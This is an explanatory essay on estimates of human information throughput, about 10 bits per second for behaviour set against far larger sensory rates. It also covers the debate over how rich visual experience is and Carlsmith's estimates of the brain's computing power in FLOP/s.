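H(A) is the entropy of the actions for an observer who doesn't know what the task requires, and H(A | C) is the entropy that remains for one who knows the full context C. Suppose a person has to press one of two equally likely keys and presses the wrong one a tenth of the time. An observer who knows the right key still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the press, as with the coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Each press therefore conveys 0.53 bits, compared with one bit if the person made no errors.

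Many of the review's examples are records or expert performances with negligible errors, so H(A | C) is effectively zero. The information rate is then the logarithm of the number of equally likely outcomes divided by the time.

### Typing, a Rubik's cube and a deck of cards

An advanced typist copies 120 words per minute, or two per second. At five characters per word and one bit per character, that is

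2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

The figure of one bit per character is Shannon's estimate for a fluent reader who has seen the preceding text. Ten keystrokes could produce about 2 × 10^14 different strings of letters and spaces, but Meister estimates in an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that a typist could create around 1,000 of them in the next second. The review supports measuring information for such a reader by noting that expert typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, so they evidently rely on the predictability of English.

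The second example separates perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry, an American teenager, set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, of which about 5.5 went on studying the cube. A cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or about 2^65. (The review prints 10^16, but its 65 bits match the larger number.) The rate is

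65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds ≈ 11.8 bits per second

Dividing by the full 12.78 seconds would give 5.1 bits per second. Zheng and Meister leave out the solving time because they want the rate of perception alone. They also note that such competitors tend to split their time about evenly between looking and turning. If slow fingers were the bottleneck, the turning should take much longer than the looking. Meister gave The Transmitter the same reply to the objection that typists are limited by their hands.

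The third example requires a longer memory. In Speed Cards, a contestant looks through a shuffled deck for as long as necessary and starts to recall the order five minutes after first seeing it. The 2018 record was 12.74 seconds. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2^226, so the rate is

226 bits ÷ 12.74 seconds ≈ 17.7 bits per second

In a related contest, the record holder memorized 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, which is only 4.9 bits per second.

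These contests are better evidence than typing in one respect, because the cube, cards and digits are in random order, so context doesn't help predict them and the choice of receiver hardly matters. But the bit rates for cards and digits differ by a factor of 3.6, although the champions memorized similar numbers of items per second (4.1 cards and 4.9 digits). This is because a card in a shuffled deck carries 4.3 bits on average, while a binary digit carries one. The similar item rates may be a coincidence, since contestants can group digits together and the digits took five minutes, compared with 13 seconds for the cards. They may also mean that memory is limited partly by the number of items, not just by their bits.

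### From 5 to 50 bits per second

The review lists twelve activities.

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 | Random digits, five minutes |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | About 5 | Up to ten equally likely lights |
| Tetris | About 7 | 36 equally likely placements of a piece |
| Typing | 10 | One bit per character |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 10 | One bit per action |
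| Moving the arm between targets | 10–12 | Speed and accuracy |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | All arrangements equally likely |
| Listening to English | About 13 | 160 words per minute, one bit per character |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 | All orders equally likely |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Letters per glance, one bit each |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | Bits per syllable |
| Recognizing drawn objects | 30–50 | Choice from 1,000 nouns |

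*On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) describes 10 bits per second as an average across such activities, but Zheng and Meister's review doesn't calculate an average. If we take the midpoint of each range, the twelve activities have a median of about 11 bits per second and a mean of 17. Zheng and Meister present 10 as a ballpark number and consider their rougher estimates reliable to within a factor of two.

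Some entries need correcting. For Tetris, the review assumes that a player can place the most flexible piece in 36 ways (four orientations times nine positions) and places three to four pieces per second. A choice from 36 equally likely options carries 5.2 bits, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second rather than the review's 7. Multiplying 36 by 3.5 and then taking the logarithm gives 7, so the error probably comes from doing these steps in the wrong order. The corrected figure is an upper limit, since a good player would never consider most placements. For StarCraft, the review's text gives 16.7 bits per second at the height of battle, based on 1,000 actions per minute, but its table gives 10.

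The figure for reading is probably too high. It assumes that the eye rests on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine new letters, or 340 to 540 words per minute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a normal speed of 238 words per minute for non-fiction, which is 20 bits per second at one bit per character.

The entry for object recognition comes from a 1956 experiment in which viewers saw 16 line drawings for half a second. Most could name two. If each name is a choice from 1,000 common nouns, two names carry 20 bits. Over the half second the drawings were visible, that is 40 bits per second. This rate excludes the time the viewers needed afterwards to work out and say what they had seen.

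The light-and-key experiments avoid that problem by measuring the whole reaction. In 1952 William Hick had people press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. Their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. A year later Ray Hyman found that reaction time rose linearly with the information in the signal, measured in bits. At 5 bits per second, each doubling of the number of equally likely choices adds about 0.2 seconds.

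### Speech at 39 or 13 bits per second

The table gives 39 bits per second for speaking and 13 for listening, even though a speaker and a listener deal with the same words at the same time. The two figures are based on different assumptions about the receiver.

The figure of 39 bits per second comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), by Coupé, Oh and colleagues, who multiplied syllables per second by bits per syllable in 17 languages. Faster languages carried fewer bits per syllable, so the products were similar. A language with 5 bits per syllable needs 7.8 syllables per second to reach 39 bits per second, and one with 7 bits needs about 5.6. To calculate the bits, the team predicted each syllable from only the one before it. A listener also knows the words, the grammar and the subject of the conversation, and can predict much more. Zheng and Meister note that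 Coupé's team acknowledged this and accepted that the true rate is lower.

*From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) used language models to predict the words in recorded English conversations from what came before. Its estimate is about 13 bits per second, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (Moore, 2025). The review's figure for listening is the same but comes from a much cruder calculation: 160 words per minute, five characters per word and one bit per character.

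The gap between 39 and 13 bits per second therefore comes mostly from how much context each estimate takes into account. Shannon's figures for printed English also fell as the reader knew more of the preceding text. Neither figure for speech includes what a voice conveys about the speaker's identity or mood, which Xie and Alanwar count separately.

A comparison between speech and a language model's output should use 13 bits per second for speech, because that figure and the 750 bits per second for DeepSeek V4 Pro both assume a fluent audience that knows the context. The model therefore delivers text almost 60 times as fast as a lecturer. Using 39 bits per second for speech would lower the ratio to about 19, because it would count three times as many bits per word for the lecturer as for the model.

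Every activity except object recognition falls between about 5 and 20 bits per second, using 13 for speech, 20 for reading and the corrected range for Tetris. "About 10" is a fair summary of that range and describes how fast practised people can make task-relevant choices. If a factor of two would change a comparison, it should use the figure for the particular task.

### A billion bits in, ten bits out

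Zheng and Meister are less interested in the 10 itself than in its ratio to what the senses take in. They estimate the input from the cones, the light-sensitive cells that people use for most daytime vision. A cone's voltage can vary over about 100 millivolts, with random noise of about 1 millivolt, and can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel then gives

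20 × log2(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second

The roughly six million cones in one eye transmit a total of 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second. Rounding this to a billion and dividing by the 10 bits per second of human behavior gives 10^8, which the review calls the sifting number. Both rates are in bits per second and describe the same person, whereas Kamble compares operations with bits.

However, the ratio compares the most information the senses could transmit with the information a person's behavior did transmit. The review acknowledges that sensory neurons rarely work at full capacity. Neighboring cones usually receive similar light, and a typist looks at a page that barely changes. The ratio also depends on where along the visual pathway researchers measure the signal.

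| Point of measurement, one eye | Bits per second | Ratio to 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the cones | 1.6 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^8 |
| Optic nerve at high firing rates | 10^8 | 10^7 |
| Optic nerve, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs | 10^7 | 10^6 |

The second row is also from the review, which multiplies a million nerve fibers by 50 signals per second and two bits per signal. Xie and Alanwar report the third, based on recordings from seven types of cell in the guinea pig's retina. Even the third row's ratio, the lowest, is a million, so the senses take in far more than a person acts on. But the factor of 100 million is close to a maximum.

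Two estimates of human learning can look contradictory because they measure information at different points. At 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, a person would absorb less than four gigabytes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun instead counts what enters the eyes, and calculates that a four-year-old has already taken in about 10^15 bytes. That is roughly 250,000 times the 100-year total, and Xie and Alanwar add that it is some fifty times the text in the largest training sets.

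Artificial neural networks also discard nearly all of their input. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, so by the review's count it reduces 1.2 million bits to 10. Zheng and Meister are puzzled that people can't run many such processes at once. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces simple decisions by monkeys, and hundreds of these circuits would fit into a square millimeter of cortex. Yet grandmasters consider chess moves one after another, and people who face two tasks at once have to delay one. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each, and called their inability to do so a deep mystery. The rate of human behavior is therefore a poor guide to the brain's computing power.

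### Where 40 to 120 came from

Kamble's range of 10 to 120 bits per second for conscious thought combines the review's figure with several older ones. These figures all come from different calculations, so the range is not a margin of error around a single quantity.

Figures of about 40 bits per second go back to reading experiments. In 1957 John Pierce and John Karlin of Bell Labs had people read aloud lists of randomly chosen words, and found a top rate of a little over 40 bits per second. The information in each word, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. A word drawn from 2,000 equally likely words carries about 11 bits, so someone who reads four per second reaches 44. Four words per second of ordinary prose would carry only about 20 bits by the review's convention. Because the words were random, the result isn't inflated by ignoring the predictability of English. Of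 the older figures, this one is the hardest to reconcile with a limit of 10, though reading aloud is a highly practised skill and doesn't require the reader to remember the words or decide anything about them.

Karl Küpfmüller, a German communications engineer, estimated that conscious activities are limited to about 50 bits per second and that silent reading comes close to this limit. An estimate for reading depends heavily on how many bits are assigned to each letter. At 20 letters per second, two bits per letter would give 40 bits per second, and one bit would give 20.

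In the 1980s the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann compiled a table that the science writer Tor Nørretranders later popularized. As Xie and Alanwar report it, the table lists 10^7 bits per second for vision, 10^6 for touch, 10^5 each for hearing and smell, 10^3 for taste, and about 40 at most for conscious processing. The senses add up to the "11 million bits per second" that still appears in popular books. Dividing by 40 gives a ratio of about 280,000, far below the review's 10^8, mainly because Zimmermann's figure for vision is much lower than the capacity of the cones. The entries for the other senses are also uncertain. A 1950s estimate put hearing at about 8,000 bits per second, a twelfth of Zimmermann's figure, and nobody has produced a modern total for touch.

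The top of Kamble's range matches a calculation by the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, whose book *Flow* (1990) made it widely known. It assumes that a person can handle seven bits at once and needs 1/18 of a second to tell one set of bits from the next:

7 × 18 = 126 bits per second

The seven comes from research on immediate memory, which found a limit of about seven chunks, not seven bits. A chunk can be a digit, a word or a familiar pattern on a chessboard, so some chunks carry far more information than others. The limit also doesn't imply that people can take in a new set of seven 18 times a second. At 126 bits per second, someone could memorize a shuffled deck of cards in under two seconds, but the record in the review is 12.74 seconds.

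The older numbers are still in use. *You Are in Control of Your State* (2026) puts the output of conscious cognition at 40 to 60 bits per second and compares it with about 10^11 neural firings per second from the senses, a gap of "roughly nine orders of magnitude". This ratio compares firings with bits, but by the review's estimate of two bits per firing, converting both sides to bits would only double it.

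### Unconscious control of movement

In 2025 the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski responded in Nature Neuroscience with *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. As Xie and Alanwar summarize it, they accept such a limit for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. Sauerbrei had made the same distinction in The New York Times (2024). He said that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but called the review's argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

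Zheng and Meister do not appear to have published a reply, but they had already separated an "outer brain", which handles fast sensory and motor signals, from an "inner brain", which makes the choices, in their review. They agree with the critics that the nervous system sends muscles far more than 10 bits per second, but disagree about whether those bits belong in a measure of behavior.

Under the review's method, how many small posture corrections count as information depends on the task. Many combinations of joint angles will keep a person upright on a pavement, so most small corrections don't change the outcome. More of them do for a gymnast on a beam. Counting the bits in every joint angle would be fair for a task that required an exact posture throughout, but it would overstate the choices involved in standing.

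The laboratory tasks in the review's table cover only a small part of this control. In Paul Fitts's 1954 experiments, people moved an arm back and forth between two targets as fast as they could. Fitts counted log2(2D/W) bits for each movement, where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Reaching a target 2 centimeters wide from 16 centimeters away counts as 4 bits, so doing it in 0.4 seconds gives 10 bits per second. The formula leaves out the work of the shoulder, trunk and legs in keeping the arm steady. The objection therefore holds against a claim about the whole nervous system, and against the review's phrase "motor function" if that includes balance. It matters little for reading, judging and approving text, the kind of work that most comparisons with language models concern.

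### Skill, choice of task and learning without noticing

Many of the review's figures come from record holders. An untrained person who needed ten minutes to memorize a deck of cards would manage 0.4 bits per second, less than a fortieth of the champion's rate. Zheng and Meister describe the rates as capacities that people reach only in demanding work or competition, and say that most of life requires less. Ten bits per second is therefore too high for an average person on an unfamiliar task.

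The choice of tasks could also make the rates look more alike than they are. Separating signal from noise requires a task with a definite right answer, which excludes activities such as dancing and dreaming, a limit acknowledged in the review. A physicist who spends a morning on a problem and then writes "no" produces one bit of output, which doesn't measure how fast the physicist was thinking. The table includes no work of this kind.

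Another objection is that people absorb much more than they can report. The review considers kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw only lines within about 20 degrees of vertical, a 40-degree range instead of the usual 180, so even if their brains learned this restriction perfectly, they would gain only log2(180/40), or about two bits. A drastic change in the brain can therefore reflect very little information, though the example doesn't show that all unconscious learning is so limited. Zheng and Meister concede that a faster route is conceivable, but they know of no convincing proposal for one.

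They do a similar calculation for feats of photographic memory. An artist who drew 1,000 buildings after a 45-minute helicopter flight, each correctly chosen from 1,000 styles, would have absorbed 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits per second. They find one exception, a 1970 report of a woman who could apparently memorize patterns of 10,000 random dots at around 100 bits per second. They don't believe it because no supporting reports have appeared.

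### Could a brain implant go faster?

Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to build a high-bandwidth link between brains and AI because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through the link at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) largely accepts the figure of 10 bits per second but interprets it as the rate of high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only a few times a second which face to turn or which learned sequence to use. Grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch all serve that decision, so the measure doesn't count them separately. Conversation is similar, because a few words can call up a large amount of knowledge that both speakers share.

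This interpretation allows for a stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that is faster than anything people express. Jiang points out that the existing measurements can't rule this out, because they all come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from more electrodes, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain speed.

Implants haven't yet tested the limit. The review mentions one that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute, or about 5 bits per second. Both were slower than a good typist, so their speeds reflect the limits of the devices more than those of the brain. A faster implant would also have to distinguish what its user wants to say from words the user is reading, imagining or holding back. Jiang considers a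 decoded word communication only once the person has selected or confirmed it, which takes time no matter how many electrodes the implant has.

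## What a person sees in a glance

Behavioral throughput counts only what people select with their actions and answers. But people who have seen something very briefly often insist that they saw more than they can report. If they are right, 10 bits per second is the rate at which people can express what they are conscious of, and they may be conscious of far more.

### Sperling's experiment

The psychologist George Sperling ran the classic test of this claim in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960). He showed five people cards with up to 12 letters and digits, lit for a twentieth of a second. When they tried to write down every symbol, they got about 4.3 right on average. They did no better with 12 symbols than with six, and keeping the light on for half a second didn't help. Memory, rather than viewing time, therefore seemed to set the limit.

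Sperling then borrowed a method from school exams, which estimate what a student knows by asking about part of it. The 12 symbols were in three rows of four, and as the light went out, a high, medium or low tone signaled which row to write down. People didn't know the row in advance, so their score on it was a fair sample of the whole card. They got about three of the four symbols right. Multiplying by the three rows gives 9.1 symbols available, more than twice as many as in a free report. When the tone came a second late, the estimate dropped to about 4.6 symbols.

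A card of 12 symbols carried 53.6 bits. Sperling estimated that 40.6 bits were available, while 4.3 symbols carry about 19 bits. A 1956 review had put the maximum that people can take in at less than 25 bits per glance. Sperling considered his 40.6 bits a lower bound, because cards with more symbols might have revealed more. But the conversion to bits counts correct symbols in full and subtracts nothing for wrong ones. Subtracting the uncertainty that errors introduce, as Zheng and Meister do, would leave roughly 30 bits if the wrong symbols were random guesses.

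In each trial, the person wrote down only one row of the card, which carries at most 17.9 bits. The rest of the 40.6 bits is what the same person could have reported if a different tone had sounded. Behavioral throughput leaves this out because it counts only the answers people give.

### Phenomenal and access consciousness

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like, such as the look of a red patch. Access consciousness is the information a person can use to reason, report and act. Block later used Sperling's result to argue that people can experience more than they can access. On this reading, people see all 12 symbols, but only about four reach the memory needed to report them before the rest fade.

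The result could also mean that the visual system briefly holds the shapes of all 12 symbols while the person is conscious of only a few, plus a general impression of rows of letters. The tone would then draw attention to one row, and that attention would make the person conscious of its symbols. Sperling's data can't show which interpretation is right, because people always named the symbols after hearing the tone, and both interpretations predict the same score.

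### The case for rich experience

*Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?* (Haun, Tononi and colleagues, 2017) argues that experience looks poor in experiments because experimenters ask narrow questions. If anyone had asked, Sperling's subjects could also have reported that the marks were black, stood in rows and columns, didn't move and had a bright background, and that they weren't seeing a Bernese mountain dog.

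Haun and colleagues give no estimate in bits. One of them, Naotsugu Tsuchiya, has since tried to measure the richness of experience by asking many more questions. In *Establishing a Massive-Report Paradigm to Reveal the Richness of Consciousness* (2019), Tsuchiya, Walter and colleagues showed people photographs for 133 milliseconds, followed by more than 640 words that might describe part of the picture. They concluded that people could express their experience at least 35 times more richly than in traditional experiments. This ratio compares methods and can't be converted into bits per second.

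Qianchen, Gallagher and Tsuchiya (2022) provide stronger evidence in *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance*. They also showed photographs for 133 milliseconds, but followed each with scrambled images meant to erase any lingering trace. Participants then saw small patches and judged whether each came from the photograph. In the larger of two experiments, 240 people judged six patches per photograph. They were more than 80 per cent accurate, and only slightly worse near the edges of the picture than in the middle. They also tended to be more confident when they were right, which suggests that they were not relying only on unconscious information.

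People did much worse when the researchers changed a single object, for instance by replacing a girl's headphones with doughnuts. For about half of the 136 pairs of pictures, they could not tell the original object from the replacement.

High accuracy with unrelated patches also requires little information. Ruling out four of every five possible patches takes log2 5, or about 2.3 bits, which is about 20 bits for the nine positions in a photograph. A larger supply of unrelated patches wouldn't raise this number, as long as people kept rejecting the same share of them. The experiment shows that people take in something from the whole picture, but its results don't require thousands of bits per glance.

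### The case for summaries and inflation

Dennett, Cohen and Kanwisher explain the feeling of richness differently in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?* (2016). In their view, people see a few items in detail and only a summary of the rest, such as its typical colors and arrangement. They cite an experiment in which people compared two arrays of 25 colored dots. Participants detected changes to the overall pattern as well as if they had seen nearly every dot, but when a change kept the pattern's statistics the same, they performed as if they had seen four or five.

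A summary could also account for much of what Haun and colleagues say Sperling's subjects could have reported, such as black marks in rows and columns. Giron, Lau and Knotts raise this objection in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*, and ask where a summary ends and rich experience begins. Haun and colleagues reply, without drawing a precise line, that nobody can imagine seeing four definite dots surrounded by only a statistical impression of others, whereas people do report seeing an array of many colored dots. That is a fair description of how the array seems, but the dispute is about whether such descriptions are reliable.

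Two well-known kinds of failure suggest that people are often aware of less of a scene than they think. In inattentional blindness, people who concentrate on one task miss something obvious, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through a group of ball players. In change blindness, they don't notice that part of a scene has changed, even when asked to report any change they see. Haun and colleagues accept that people can miss the gorilla, but reply that the same viewers still experience the players, the colors, the background and the space around them. *An embarrassment of richnesses* (2024) similarly argues that such failures are compatible with experience being as rich as it seems. The failures might also occur because people see a detail but then forget it, or don't compare it with what came before. Ward (2018), in *Downgraded phenomenology*, considers these explanations but still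 concludes that awareness is sparse.

Zheng and Meister side with the skeptics and attribute the impression of detail to "subjective inflation", because people who took in vivid detail everywhere would perceive far more than 10 bits per second. People believe the edges of the scene are sharp because they find detail wherever they look. Readers can test this by staring at one letter on a page and counting how many letters they can recognize on either side, or by asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table.

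Neither test settles what people experience. The first measures whether they can recognize letters, and someone may see a shape without being able to name it. The second depends on memory. Color is also a weaker example of inflation than Zheng and Meister suggest. Haun and colleagues cite a demonstration in which colored circles grow larger toward the edge to compensate for the lower resolution of vision there, and the outer circles look as vivid as the central ones. Critics in the symposium replied that real objects don't grow when a person looks away from them. Haun and colleagues answered that natural scenes contain patches of color of every size, including ones large enough for the edge of vision. This is a good argument that people see color at the edge of vision, but not that they see fine detail there.

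Experiments in which people look for faint shapes provide more direct evidence for inflation. Even when people can detect shapes equally well at the center and edge of their vision, they more often report a shape that isn't there at the edge. Haun and colleagues accept that this bias exists but argue that it matters only for things that are barely visible.

### A test from 2025

A recent experiment tested whether the surplus in Sperling's task is conscious. It was based on the assumption that people can judge their own accuracy better when they are conscious of the information behind an answer. In an earlier study, people judged their accuracy about equally well for the brief surplus and for ordinary short-term memory. But the researchers in that study pointed to the item before asking about it, and the philosopher Ian Phillips objected that pointing might have made people conscious of the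 item.

In *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025) showed 101 people a ring of letters for a quarter of a second. Instead of using a pointer, they then named a letter and asked where it had been, either a quarter of a second or eight seconds after the ring disappeared. The software adjusted the number of letters so that everyone was right about half the time at both delays.

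As in Sperling's experiment, people could handle more letters when the question came early. But their confidence was then a poorer guide to whether they were right, which counts against the view that all the letters were fully conscious. The difference was small, at about 0.03 in one analysis, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The early question may also have come too late to capture the full surplus of letters, since one of Sperling's subjects had lost most of it after a quarter of a second. The planned test also didn't support inflation, the usual explanation of why experience seems rich, because people were less confident with the early question, not more.

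### Detail that carries no bits

Some researchers take positions between the two sides. Rosenholtz (2017), in *What Modern Vision Science Reveals About the Awareness Puzzle*, attributes both the richness and the failures to the visual system encoding the whole scene as summary statistics. These statistics support a good deal of perception but leave people unable to do certain hard tasks. The review *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (2026) adds that the brain may reconstruct missing detail, either by extending what a person has just seen at the center of gaze or by drawing on knowledge of how such scenes usually look.

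If the brain fills in parts of a scene, experience could be rich and still carry little information. Suppose someone glances at a brick wall and the brain fills in the bricks at the edge from those in the middle. The person may vividly experience hundreds of bricks, but the filled-in ones add no bits about the wall, because the brain derived them from what it already had. The person could therefore be right about having a detailed experience and still know very little about the details of the scene. Haun and colleagues insist that an illusory experience is still an experience, which is compatible with a low rate of information about the world.

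Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024) report that researchers still disagree about whether experience is rich or sparse. Haun and Tononi (2025) have since returned to the subject in *The unfathomable richness of seeing*.

### From 10 to 375,000 bits per second

Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, does put a number on experience, at about 25,000 bits per visual frame. A frame here is the shortest moment of vision that a person can consciously tell apart from the next. The calculation starts with high-definition video, which looks as good as the original to most viewers when compressed to 8 million bits per second. At 30 frames per second, that is 267,000 bits per frame. Knight divides by about ten to allow for further limits of human vision and gives a plausible range of 10,000 to 50,000 bits. At 15 distinguishable frames per second, the rate Knight uses, vision alone would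 come to

25,000 × 15 = 375,000 bits per second

This is 37,500 times the 10 bits per second of human behavior, mainly because Knight counts every difference that would make one picture look different from another, while Zheng and Meister count only differences that change what a person does in a task. If a typist's page were slightly yellower, Knight would count it as a different picture, but the typist would press the same keys.

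Knight's number is also uncertain, partly because the division by ten is a judgment rather than a measurement. Compressed video has to look right wherever a viewer happens to look, so it includes detail that no single glance takes in. Natural scenes also vary in how much information they contain, while a card with 12 symbols in a familiar typeface and layout takes only Sperling's 53.6 bits to describe.

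The information that reaches the brain limits how much of an experience can be about the scene in front of the eyes. *The restless brain* (2015) estimates that only about 10^4 bits per second reach the input layer of the visual cortex. If so, 375,000 bits per second can't all be about the current scene. But the same review puts the output of the retina at 10^6 bits per second, a hundredth of Zheng and Meister's estimate for the optic nerve, so this limit is also uncertain.

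Knight then argues that the brain can't be a digital computer, because a century of experience would take 9.46 × 10^15 bits and the brain can store only about 2.8 × 10^15. Most of the 9.46 × 10^15 bits comes from touch, at 150,000 bits per frame. Without touch, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^15 bits, which would fit. Knight also assumes that the brain must store every past frame because earlier experiences affect later ones. But an earlier experience can affect later ones without being stored in full, just as a bank can store a balance without storing the list of payments that produced it.

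Writers use "bandwidth" loosely. *The restless brain*, for example, puts the bandwidth of conscious awareness at 100 bits per second or less and explains this as what people "see". The table separates three meanings of the term.

| Meaning of "conscious bandwidth" | What counts as information | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What a person selects by acting or answering | Outcomes that matter to the task | About 10 bits per second |
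| What a person could report about a glance if asked in time | Symbols in whichever row the tone might indicate | About 40 bits per glance, by Sperling's count |
| What a person experiences | Every difference the person could consciously notice | No agreed figure; Knight estimates 25,000 bits per frame |

### Which meaning to use

Decisions depend on what a person can report and act on. Suppose an operator glances at a screen with 12 readings, one of which shows a fault. The operator may have experienced all 12, but if they remember only four a second later, they will base the decision on those four. An alarm that points to the faulty reading helps, but once the screen goes dark, it has to come within a fraction of a second.

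The same applies to accountability. When an investigator asks what the operator noticed and why they approved an action, the answer can include only what the operator can report. Richer experience that didn't affect the decision doesn't make the review more thorough, so the 375,000 bits per second are no reason to expect more of a human reviewer.

Behavioral throughput is a poor guide to how much a mind experiences. Someone lying still and watching clouds selects almost nothing but still has a visual experience. Animals' experiences are even harder to assess because animals can't describe what they see. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020) treats the amount of visual content an animal experiences at one time as one component of perceptual richness, along with how fine a difference it can notice and how well it can sort what it sees into categories. The paper rates each sense separately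 because an animal can have richer experiences in one sense than in another. Elephants, for example, probably have richer experiences of smell than humans but less detailed visual ones. Researchers have to infer these experiences from what animals can tell apart, but an animal, like a person, might tell two things apart without being conscious of the difference.

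## Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. Nobody can count a brain's FLOP directly, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, and the 10 bits per second of human behavior are a poor guide to the brain's computing power. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to forecast when advanced AI might arrive.

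Carlsmith's example tasks include solving a complex software problem within an hour of reading its description, reviewing a submission to the journal Nature within a week, and getting a perfect score in six hours on new problems from the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates. Only the inputs and outputs matter, so the estimate doesn't cover whether a computer that could do such tasks would be conscious.

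Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer can study the steel bridge and work out a number of bricks that would certainly be enough, even if a cleverer design could use fewer, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. The FLOP/s estimate is likewise an amount meant to be enough, and not necessarily the minimum. It assumes that the computer also has the right software and enough memory, and that it can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, which real chips running language models often can't.

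### Synapses, firing rates and neuron models

Carlsmith gives most weight to his first method, which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms. A process inside a cell can affect how the brain performs a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second on average:

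10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second

Many earlier estimates used higher firing rates, sometimes 100 per second. Carlsmith rejects these mainly because spikes take energy. By one 2003 calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would already use more energy than the whole brain consumes.

In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. At the high end, Carlsmith allows 100 FLOP per signal. This covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how a spike's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, and leaves room for other complications. Multiplying these figures by the number of signals per second gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

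The model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has at least 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to update every neuron thousands of times a second, while a synapse needs a calculation only when a spike arrives. The amount of computation this takes depends on how detailed the model is.

| Model of a neuron | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
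|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in artificial neural networks | 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model of spiking | 1 ms | 13,000 | About 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of currents through the cell membrane | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | About 10^17 |
| Seven-layer neural network | 1 ms | 20 billion | 2 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary and expects many computational neuroscientists to agree, so he uses it for the high end of his estimate. This part of the budget therefore also ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

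The range for synapses depends heavily on counting spikes instead of time steps. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times more than a simulation that used one FLOP per spike. Carlsmith argues that a synapse without a spike adds nothing to the sum, so a well-designed computer could skip it. His argument is reasonable if the synapse's strength stays constant between spikes, but less so if the synapse processes information in other ways during that time.

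### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

The second method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already approximate, and scales up. The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, is a convenient choice because researchers can control its input and record its output. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated it as a detector of edges and motion, with a million output fibers, 100 calculations per detection and ten detections per second:

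10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses. Moravec's count therefore implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

But besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light and signals when an expected flash doesn't appear. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's spikes need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, which scales to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

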